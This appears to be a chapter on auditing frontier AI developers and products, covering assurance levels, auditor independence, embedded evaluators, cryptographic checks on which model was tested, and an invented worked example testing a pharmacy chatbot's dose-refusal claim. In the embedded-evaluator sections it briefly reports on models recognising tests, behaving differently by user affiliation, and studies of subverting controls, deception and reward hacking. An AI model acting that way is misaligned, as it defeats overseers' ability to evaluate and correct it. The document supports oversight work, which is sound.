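| AAL-4 (very high) | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

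Brundage and colleagues say there is "very high uncertainty" about the costs. The last two columns are judgements about what a competent auditor should find, not measured detection rates.

Suppose the developer of the telephone company's model states that it tested every version before release. At AAL-1, the auditor tests one system and largely trusts the developer's statement about the others. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the developer's tests, reads the records of release decisions and checks statistically that the tested model is the one in use. This can expose a developer that showed only its favourable results. But the auditor still assumes that the sampled areas are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them, so they would probably miss a carefully hidden version. At AAL-3, the auditor can examine every model and the records of how the developer used its computers,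 and would have a good chance of finding the hidden version.

AAL-3 is the lowest level at which Brundage and colleagues say an auditor can detect material misrepresentations. Forged approvals like those alleged in the Delve case would probably pass an audit at AAL-1, and a careful forger might also get through at AAL-2. An auditor at a lower level can still find a false statement by asking a good question, as METR did with Anthropic's account of its employee survey, but a clean report at AAL-1 or AAL-2 isn't enough to rule out deception.

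Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. The review relied heavily on Anthropic's own answers, which METR could not publish.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become achievable by the middle of the year. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 then infeasible, but thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-2 is a realistic target, but audits at that level could still miss sophisticated fraud.

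A higher level of access is justified when a wrong conclusion would do serious harm or the auditee has strong reasons to cut corners. But the study of access, data and compute found that adding test questions can improve a fairness measurement more than looking inside the model.

The telephone company can't order an AAL audit of its chatbot, because the levels apply to frontier developers and not to firms that only build on their models. It can still copy the most useful part of the scheme by requiring its auditor to list every statement accepted without checking.

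### Judging a whole company from one component

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the developer as a whole to avoid abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about one component but wrong about the company. They describe four sources of these errors, including configuration drift.

An audit of one system can miss risks in the developer's other systems, a problem called portfolio blindness. A developer runs many systems at once, including research models, partner previews, customer-specific versions and internal tools. An auditor may correctly find that the public chatbot is well controlled and miss an internal agent that has far fewer users but can change the developer's code.

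Safe components can also combine into an unsafe system. A model may refuse a harmful request in one conversation, yet carry it out in pieces when software chains several tool calls together. Conversely, strong controls may keep the risk low even when the model itself is worrying. An auditor who tests only the model will misjudge the system's risk in both cases.

The last source is a mismatch in security. The developer may protect its public service well but leave its stored model weights exposed. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the filters the auditor tested.

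These errors are the reason to examine governance and computing hardware together with the models. An auditor who knows who wrote a document and what that person stood to gain can better judge how far to trust it. Records of computer use can point to a model that nobody mentioned. But a fixed budget spread over a whole company pays for less testing of each system. Brundage and colleagues accept that some audits will focus on a single component, as long as the auditor states what would have to be true for the result to represent the company.

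People can also make the opposite error, for example when a customer assumes that the developer's certificate covers the chatbot. Even an AAL-3 audit of the whole developer would not cover the price lists that the telephone company uploaded.

### Who selects and pays the auditor

The auditee usually chooses and pays its auditor. A contract can prohibit a fee that depends on the result, but the auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work or access to the developer's next model.

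Letting a developer choose its auditor can distort the outcome, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a developer's safeguards are borderline and each auditor has a 30% chance of judging them adequate, independently of the others. If the developer sounds out five auditors and hires the most favourable, it has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of finding at least one that approves. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to make this harder. A commissioner can also ask the auditee to disclose which other firms it approached.

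Relying heavily on one client can also compromise an auditor's independence. In other fields, doubts arise when a client provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. To keep a single $1 million AAL-2 audit within the 15% limit, an auditor would need about $6.7 million in annual fees, and $10 million to keep it within 10%. Many specialist evaluators are small and there are few frontier developers, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold. That would be practical, but it would accept a greater risk to auditors' independence.

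Others could pay for the audit. Insurers have a financial reason to want an accurate result, because they lose money if they underestimate the risk. That incentive covers only the harms they insure, and some have begun to exclude harm from AI. A regulator could run a common fund, or the industry could pay a levy. Customers could also pay, but if the telephone company alone hired the auditor to examine the developer, the examination would be second-party under ISO/IEC's definition. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well these arrangements work and recommended none of them, though they wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026.

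Nonprofit evaluators can raise money from donors instead of charging developers. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. A nonprofit with that much funding doesn't need a developer's fee, although it's still worth checking who the funders are. It still needs the developer's permission to see anything confidential.

### Advice, shares and cooling-off periods

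An auditor who helped design a control has a reason to find that it works. ISO's rules therefore keep certifiers out of consultancy, and Brundage and colleagues want AI audit firms to keep auditing strictly separate from consulting. If a firm wrote the developer's release procedure, a different firm should audit that procedure. Whoever commissions the audit should ask about past and current work for the developer by both the auditor and its subcontractors.

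Shares are harder to deal with because many experts on frontier AI own stock in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such stock directly and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Former employees of a private company may be unable to sell their shares quickly. Auditors can also own a small part of a listed AI company through an index fund, and the rules for that case still need more detail.

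A cooling-off period is a minimum time between working for an auditor and working for a company it audits. It has to apply in both directions, because someone who recently left the developer may be auditing their own or a former colleague's decisions, and someone who hopes to join the developer soon has a reason to avoid a harsh finding. But there are few specialists, and a long period would exclude many of them. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task, but not lead the audit.

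### Who may publish the findings

The auditee has good reasons to keep some findings confidential. A full report on how testers bypassed a safeguard would help attackers, and details of training methods would help competitors. Brundage and colleagues propose that the board and senior executives receive the full report and that the public receive a summary, with a statement by the auditor that the summary is fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions.

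The contract should distinguish a right to redact from a right to veto. A veto lets the company suppress a bad report completely, but with only a right to redact, it can remove facts and the auditor can still publish a conclusion. The auditor also needs the right to disclose that the company made redactions and whether they affected the evidence behind the conclusion. METR used this right in its October assessment of Anthropic, which includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

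Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference if the auditee withholds a record without adequate justification, as financial auditors do when they qualify an opinion or decline to give one. The scope section of the report should name what the auditee refused to provide.

### Evaluators embedded in the companies

Some evaluators now work inside the developers they examine. In an essay on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies to slow the improvement of AI's capabilities and proposed this arrangement so that outsiders could verify the slowdown. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge the same day.

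The main argument for embedding evaluators is that many problems arise before outside testers normally see a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a misaligned model could do serious damage during internal use, that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, and that models may recognise a test. It argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research is an embedded evaluator and so has an interest in this argument, but the point about internal use doesn't depend on who makes it.

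An embedded evaluator can also talk to staff. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes the mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that auditors primarily need access to staff, and that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none.

Chiodo nevertheless opposes embedding because evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with employees come to see them as friends and find it harder to criticise them. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The US has long placed inspectors inside nuclear plants and supervisors inside large banks, so the risk hasn't made the practice unworkable elsewhere. But those inspectors and supervisors work for public bodies, and a bank can't end its supervisors' access if it dislikes a finding.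 Rotating the evaluators and having colleagues outside the company review their conclusions would reduce the risk at AI developers.

The evaluator's affiliation may affect the model's answers. In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI laboratory. An evaluator who uses an employee account should repeat some tests from an ordinary customer account.

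#### Anthropic's arrangements

Six METR employees have employee-like access at Anthropic and use company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) adds that Anthropic can't veto publication of their conclusions. Anthropic can still require redactions of sensitive material, though Amodei has ruled out removing a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

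METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic over the early warning threshold, which is some evidence that the arrangement allows criticism. But the disagreement doesn't show what would happen after a finding that could stop a release.

Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and with the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include holding no shares in the company they evaluate. According to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI. That doesn't disqualify its testers, but readers of their reports should ask how much Accenture earns from Anthropic and from selling services built on Claude. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no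 standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report.

#### OpenAI's arrangements

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols that include a secure on-site environment, dispute resolution, conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and rules on publication.

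The tasks are narrower than at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the company's controls. They will examine whether training encourages such behaviour, whether evaluations can bring it out, whether it occurs in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Because Transluce will mainly assess OpenAI's tests, a favourable report would not by itself show that the models behave well.

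NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but finds that the pilots fall short of the pledge. OpenAI presents the pilots as part of its commitments under the White House accord, which are weaker than the pledge.

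Apollo Research negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent a definitive finding. If Apollo had lacked that right, the public could have mistaken "we found no subversion" for a result of the broader investigation.

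#### Embedded work and the assurance levels

These arrangements don't fit neatly into the AALs. METR's access at Anthropic goes well beyond AAL-1, but METR published its assessment only three weeks after Anthropic announced the access, while Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-2 as taking months. Apollo's four-month pilot would be long enough for AAL-2, but it covers only one kind of risk. AAL-3 would require a commitment of several years and the authority to examine any area of concern, whereas the pilots last six weeks and four months and have a fixed scope. They could still be useful preparation for AAL-3, because embedding is one way to get the continuous view it requires.

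A commissioner should therefore not treat "embedded" as a degree of assurance. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) proposes starting with a specific safety claim, which the evaluator tries to verify or falsify and then reports on publicly. Apollo warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

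### Proposals for overseeing the auditors

Better contracts don't help a reader who can't judge whether the auditor did the work. Three proposals would give that task to someone else.

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, with a basic tier that covers AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and endorsements for specialities such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work on an audit, which would help academics enter the field.

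They also propose a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US created after Enron and other scandals to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The AI version would be a nonprofit whose standards need final government approval. It would inspect auditors' work, for example by having another auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and could fine auditors or revoke their accreditation. Several governments could appoint its board members to make capture by one government less likely.

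The third proposal, in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), would create a federal clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would accredit and oversee audit firms, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit.

| | Accreditation programme | PCAOB-style body | Clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Checks auditors' competence | Sets standards, inspects audits, punishes bad ones | Accredits auditors and assigns them to audits |
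| Who selects the auditor | Usually the auditee | Usually the auditee | The clearinghouse |
| Who pays for audits | Usually the auditee | Usually the auditee, unless the rules change | Developers, through a common fee structure |
| Main weakness | A competent auditor can still do a poor audit | Inspections mostly come after customers have relied on the report | Developers can stay out, and one body holds a lot of power |

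Only the clearinghouse would directly prevent an auditee from shopping for an auditor. In the earlier example, neutral assignment would cut the chance of a favourable verdict on borderline safeguards from 83% to 30%. But the developers with the most to hide are the least likely to join unless large customers or the law require it. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. This is a reason to rely on private auditors, but a federal clearinghouse could face the same political pressure as other agencies.

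A PCAOB-style body would catch more superficial work, because an inspector who repeats an audit can find that the original auditor never tested a control. Combining these inspections with neutral assignment would cover more of the known failures than accreditation alone. Accreditation would probably be quickest to set up, since it doesn't need a new law.

Many advocates of accreditation would benefit from it. Desai, who wants stricter rules for assessors, sells AI audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, the AI Underwriting Company (the firm behind AIUC-1) and the testing company UL Solutions. Accreditation could bring such organisations work and keep cheaper competitors out. Their interest is a good reason to keep audit firms from controlling the body that writes the entry requirements. It doesn't make the argument wrong, however, and the paper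 also proposes measures that would cost auditors money, such as inspections, fines and limits on consulting.

The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a poorly designed auditing system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". This could happen if a law shielded developers from liability in return for passing an audit. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that giving developers broad protection from liability in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off.

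### Technical proof of which model the auditor tested

Signed records from secure hardware are better evidence of a model's identity than its answers. Combined with cryptography, they could link a live model to an audit report in three steps:

1. During the model audit, the auditor runs the file containing the model's weights through a hash function. This produces a short code, and changing even one weight produces a different code. The auditor prints the code in the report.
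2. When the developer later loads the model, a protected area of the processor calculates the code again and signs it with a key that the developer can't read.
3. The telephone company checks the signature and compares the code with the one in the report.

If the codes match, the processor has loaded the audited weights, but the match doesn't show that the model is safe. The telephone company still needs a technical link between the signed record and its own connection, because the developer could run the audited model on one machine and answer customers from another. The code also covers only what the auditor hashed, so if the auditor left out the filters and instructions, the developer could switch off a filter without changing the code.

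During the test, the protected area can also keep the auditor's questions secret from the developer and the developer's weights secret from the auditor. Both load their material into it, and it returns only the score. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on Nvidia's H100 chips. According to Brundage and colleagues, the tests had covered only small systems not in commercial use.

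A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that a calculation was correct, which anyone can check without seeing the private data in it. A developer could publish the code of its model and then prove that a particular answer, or a whole test score, came from the model with that code. Customers would not have to trust an auditor or a chip manufacturer to confirm this. Researchers are working on certificates for properties such as fairness and privacy, but in January 2026 the proofs still required too much computation for practical use at scale.

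These methods apply to models the auditor knows about. To look for others, an auditor can use compute accounting, which compares a company's computing capacity with the jobs it has declared. Suppose a developer's 10,000 chips run nonstop for 30 days, for a total of 7.2 million chip-hours. If the declared jobs add up to 6.9 million, an undisclosed training run on those chips can have used at most 300,000 chip-hours. The result depends on a correct count of the chips and honest records of each job. Brundage and colleagues therefore want further research on "proof of training", cryptographic evidence that a job matched the developer's declaration.

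Some serious deceptions use almost no computing power. An employee can disable a safety feature in seconds or carry a model's weights out of the building on a USB stick, and neither would show up in a count of chip-hours. For such cases, Brundage and colleagues recommend paying employees who report what the company concealed from the auditor.

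## Checking one safety claim through all three layers: a worked example

Suppose a vendor sells a health assistant, a chatbot that answers questions about medicines on pharmacies' websites. The vendor's October brochure promises: "Our certified assistant refuses 99% of requests for drug doses, and staff review every flagged conversation within a day." The vendor, the brochure and all figures about them are invented. Before buying, a pharmacy chain wants to know whether it can rely on this sentence. The chain's checks are a second-party examination, but a third-party auditor could take the same steps.

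### Splitting the claim

| Part of the claim | Layer | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| "certified" | Governance | The certificate, its scope and confirmation from the certifier |
| "refuses 99% of requests for drug doses" | Model, for the vendor's test result; deployment, for the assistant that customers use | The full test report and a live test |
| "staff review … within a day" | Governance | Timestamps from the ticketing system |
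| "every flagged conversation" | Governance, for the reviews; deployment, for what the system flags | Known failures traced through the flagging log |

The chain first has to decide what counts as a refusal. An assistant can decline to recommend a dose and then quote one from a leaflet, so the chain counts any answer that contains a dose as a failure. The result also depends on who marks the answers. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compared how chatbots moderate sensitive statements on their websites and through their APIs, the connections that other software uses to reach a model. Gemini's website moderated twice as often as its API with GPT-4o as the judge, and seven times as often with Claude. The chain therefore needs the same marking rule for both tests, and preferably the same marker.

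"Within a day" is ambiguous too. The vendor confirms in writing that it means 24 hours from the flag, including weekends.

The chain then works through eight steps, starting with the cheapest:

1. Obtain the full reports, not the badge.
2. Confirm the certificate with its issuer.
3. Compare the certificate's scope with the product.
4. Match the model version in the test report with the one in use.
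5. Re-perform a sample of staff reviews.
6. Test the live product.
7. Ask for incidents and unfavourable results.
8. Record every refusal of access, from the first step onwards.

### Checking the documents

The chain has to ask the vendor for the reports, because certifiers generally can't disclose information about a client without its written consent. NABCB, India's accreditation board for certifiers, reproduces this ISO/IEC 17021-1 rule in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). SOC 2 reports are restricted to parties who know enough about the system to understand them, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. A vendor can therefore have good reasons not to publish a report, but fewer reasons to withhold it from a serious buyer who signs a confidentiality agreement.

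The vendor sends an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a model audit report. In May, a laboratory sent 1,000 dose questions in English to version 2.3 of the vendor's model through the API and counted 992 refusals.

To confirm the certificate, the chain writes to the certifier, which normally has to disclose the certificate's status, scope and location on request. The chain can also search IAF CertSearch, a database that ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification* recommends. An entry confirms that the certificate is valid and that the certifier is accredited for that standard. A missing entry doesn't prove forgery, because the database includes only accredited certificates and its use isn't compulsory, as indicated by the title of *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* from Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS.

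The certificate is valid, but its scope is "development of language software, Leeds". The employees who review flagged conversations work in Porto, so the certifier had no reason to examine their work.

The phrase "certified assistant" would be wrong even with a wider scope. ISO/IEC 42006, as reproduced by NABCB, requires certifiers to state on the certificate that it doesn't authorise product labels, and to identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on. The chain can ask for that version and check whether the vendor left out a control the claim depends on.

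To confirm the model version, the vendor sends a screenshot of its settings showing version 2.3. The chain asks for the hosting company's release record as independent confirmation, but the vendor refuses on security grounds, and the chain notes the refusal. Even a matching version name would leave some doubt. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested the same API endpoint twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed.

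### Re-performing the staff reviews

The vendor reports that staff reviewed all 1,200 conversations flagged in September and October within 24 hours. The chain could ask the team leader whether this is true, but PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on evidence for auditors of listed companies, says that questioning staff is not enough by itself to show that a control works. The standard also treats evidence that auditors obtain directly as more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly.

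The auditor draws 60 conversations at random from the flagging log, not from the folder of completed reviews. The auditor then watches an employee export the matching tickets, including the timestamps' edit history, because copies could hide a forgery.

Staff had closed 54 of the 60 tickets within 24 hours. Four took between 31 and 66 hours, all of them flagged on a Friday or Saturday, and two had no review at all. One missing review is enough to disprove "every". The rate of timely reviews is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 80% to 95%.

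A timestamp shows when someone closed a ticket, but not whether they read the conversation. The auditors therefore review the 58 conversations again, after staff. They disagree with three of the staff's decisions, where staff had marked "no dose given" although the assistant had given one.

### Testing the live assistant

After getting permission from another pharmacy's website, the chain sends its assistant 1,000 new dose questions between 12 and 23 October, using ordinary customer accounts and a fresh conversation for each question. It draws the questions from the laboratory's question bank by the same rule as in May, so the two sets are comparable. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) limited themselves to 150 queries per three hours. At that pace, 1,000 questions would take about 20 hours.

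In both sets, 300 questions concern a child's dose. Such questions can reach a differently configured product. When Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) put 50 patients' questions to ChatGPT for *Challenges of Auditing*, its health mode failed to activate for eight questions, all about another person's health.

The assistant refuses 965 of the 1,000 requests and gives a dose in the other 35. The calculation tests whether chance could explain the difference from the model audit:

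- Refusal rates: 992 / 1,000 = 99.2% and 965 / 1,000 = 96.5%, a difference of 2.7 percentage points.
- Combined rate: (992 + 965) / 2,000 = 0.9785.
- Standard error of the difference, if the true rates are equal: √(0.9785 × 0.0215 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.0065.
- z = 0.027 / 0.0065 ≈ 4.2, which means that the difference is about 4.2 standard errors.

If the true rates were equal, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about three times in 100,000 comparisons. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, provided that the questions are independent. If many were near-copies, so that each set of 1,000 contained only as much information as 250 independent questions, z would fall to about 2.1 and chance would be harder to dismiss. If both tests had used the same 1,000 questions, the results would have to be compared question by question.

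If customers make 20,000 dose requests a month, a failure rate of 0.8% means 160 answers that give a dose, and a rate of 3.5% means 700.

The chain then looks up its 35 failures in the flagging log and finds only 14 of them. The other 21 never reached the staff in Porto. The vendor could review every flagged conversation within an hour and still miss 60% of these failures.

### Explaining the difference

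Differences of this size between an API and a website are common. Wang and colleagues compared seven chatbot systems with the closest matching APIs on nine benchmarks, and the APIs scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. But the direction can vary. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), three of four models were more sycophantic on their websites, but DeepSeek sided with users on moral questions less often on its website (43.0%) than through its API (82.3%). Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's answers to health questions included a statement such as "I can't" in 42% of API runs and 25% of ChatGPT runs. They didn't measure refusals to give doses, but the result shows that a model's caution can depend on whether it is used through the API or the website.

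| Possible explanation | Innocent or culpable | Evidence that would help to separate it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| The markers applied the rule differently | Innocent | One person marks both sets of answers without knowing which is which |
| The website uses instructions, tools or settings that the API test lacked | Innocent, unless the vendor knew of the effect and hid it | The same questions through both routes on the same day |
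| The vendor or its host changed something after May | Innocent, unless the vendor knew of the effect and hid it | A dated change log and a retest of the May configuration |
| The vendor gave the laboratory an unusually cautious version | Culpable | The host's release record, or a technical comparison of the two models |
| The vendor's system recognised the laboratory's account and was stricter with it | Culpable | The same questions from the laboratory's account and a new one |
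| The vendor showed only its best test run | Culpable | Computing logs that list every run |

Two of these tests are easy to misread. If the chain adds the website's instructions to its API requests and the difference remains, that doesn't prove the vendor switched models. Wang and colleagues tried this with publicly circulated instructions for five systems, and the average absolute gap in accuracy fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. A comparison of the models' answers can also raise suspicion about an honest host. Of 36 endpoints examined for *API-TAIL*, 10 served heavily compressed models, added their own instructions or ignored the requested randomness setting.

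The last explanation in the table can't account for the difference by itself. If version 2.3 had refused only 96.5% of requests in May, the chance of at least 992 refusals in one test would have been less than one in ten million. A vendor couldn't repeat the test often enough to get that result by luck, although it could have tried different versions.

The chain's request for incidents and unfavourable results provides a better lead. The vendor hands over its change log, nine complaints about doses and two weaker test results from older versions, but refuses to provide the computing logs that would show whether the list of tests is complete. The change log shows that the vendor connected the assistant to a library of patient leaflets on 3 September. Six of the nine complaints came after that date, and all six concerned children.

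The chain finds 24 of its 35 failures among the 300 questions about children (an 8% failure rate) and 11 among the other 700 (1.6%). At the chain's request, the vendor switches off the library in a test copy of the assistant, and the chain asks 300 new questions about children. Only four answers contain a dose. Replacing the 24 failures with these four would raise the overall refusal rate to 98.5%. The remaining difference from 99.2% has a z of about 1.5, so chance could explain it. The library is therefore probably the main cause.

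Adding the library may have been an innocent mistake, but the vendor still printed "99%" in October after logging the first of the six complaints on 9 September. This is evidence that the vendor had reason to doubt the figure, but not that it meant to deceive anyone.

The chain has now recorded two refusals by the vendor, one to share the release record and one to share the computing logs. For each, the chain notes the date, the vendor's reason and the conclusion that the refusal weakens. The chain also asks what the vendor withheld from the certifier. ISO/IEC 42006 requires certifiers to ask clients about confidential material before an audit, and not to proceed if they can't audit adequately without that material.

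### What each piece of evidence would have suggested alone

A reader with only the certificate would have known that the vendor had a certified management system in Leeds, and might have inferred that someone had tested the assistant. The certificate remained valid after the vendor added the library, so it didn't reveal the change.

A reader with only the benchmark result would probably have accepted the claim, since 99.2% is above 99%. But even for the model alone, the evidence was weak, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 98.4% to 99.6%, which includes values below 99%. NIST distinguishes a system's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions, and the brochure's claim is about the wider set.

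A reader who saw only the live test would have rightly rejected the 99% figure. But they might also have accused the vendor of inventing it, because they wouldn't have known about the test in May. They would have had no evidence about the staff reviews and no explanation for the failures.

### Wording the finding

The chain could record its result as follows:

> The pharmacy chain examined the vendor's health assistant on one pharmacy website, in English, from 12 to 23 October 2026, and staff reviews of conversations flagged in September and October. The assistant refused 965 of 1,000 requests for drug doses (96.5%, 95% confidence interval 95.2% to 97.5%), which contradicts the advertised 99%. Of 60 flagged conversations, staff reviewed 54 within 24 hours, four later and two not at all, so the claim about reviews is also false. The system had flagged only 14 of the 35 answers that contained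 a dose. The vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is valid but covers neither the assistant nor the office that carries out the reviews. A laboratory measured a refusal rate of 99.2% in May, and a leaflet library added on 3 September probably explains most of the difference. The vendor refused access to the relevant records, so the chain could not confirm that the website uses the model version tested in May or that the chain had seen every test result. The chain did not test other languages or longer conversations. This finding no longer applies if the vendor changes the model, its instructions, its filters or the library.

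The last paragraph follows Brundage and colleagues' recommendation that findings include the conditions under which they hold and expire when those conditions change. The finding has no AI Assurance Level, but it lists what the chain couldn't verify. Very rare failures could still have gone unnoticed in 1,000 questions.

The untested languages are a gap. In a study of 15 models, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) found soft moderation, such as evasive replies, in 14.3% of German contexts and 24.9% of Zulu ones. A chain whose customers speak several languages should repeat the test in each.

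### Warning signs in a report

None of these signs proves that a claim is false, but each is a reason to ask for more evidence:

- The report gives a percentage without the number of questions, the test date or the exact version.
- The scope names a company or office, while the advertisement names a product.
- The auditor relied mainly on what staff said. Journal of Accountancy warns of this in rushed SOC 2 reports.
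- The risks, sample sizes and test procedures are identical to those in another client's report.
- The period ended months ago. SecureWorld's *SOC 2 Reports* advises asking for a "bridge letter" that explains the gap, but such a letter is normally the vendor's own statement and not new audit evidence.
- The report covers many controls over a long period and mentions no exceptions, incidents or failed tests.
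- The report doesn't say what the auditee refused to provide, or whether it refused anything.
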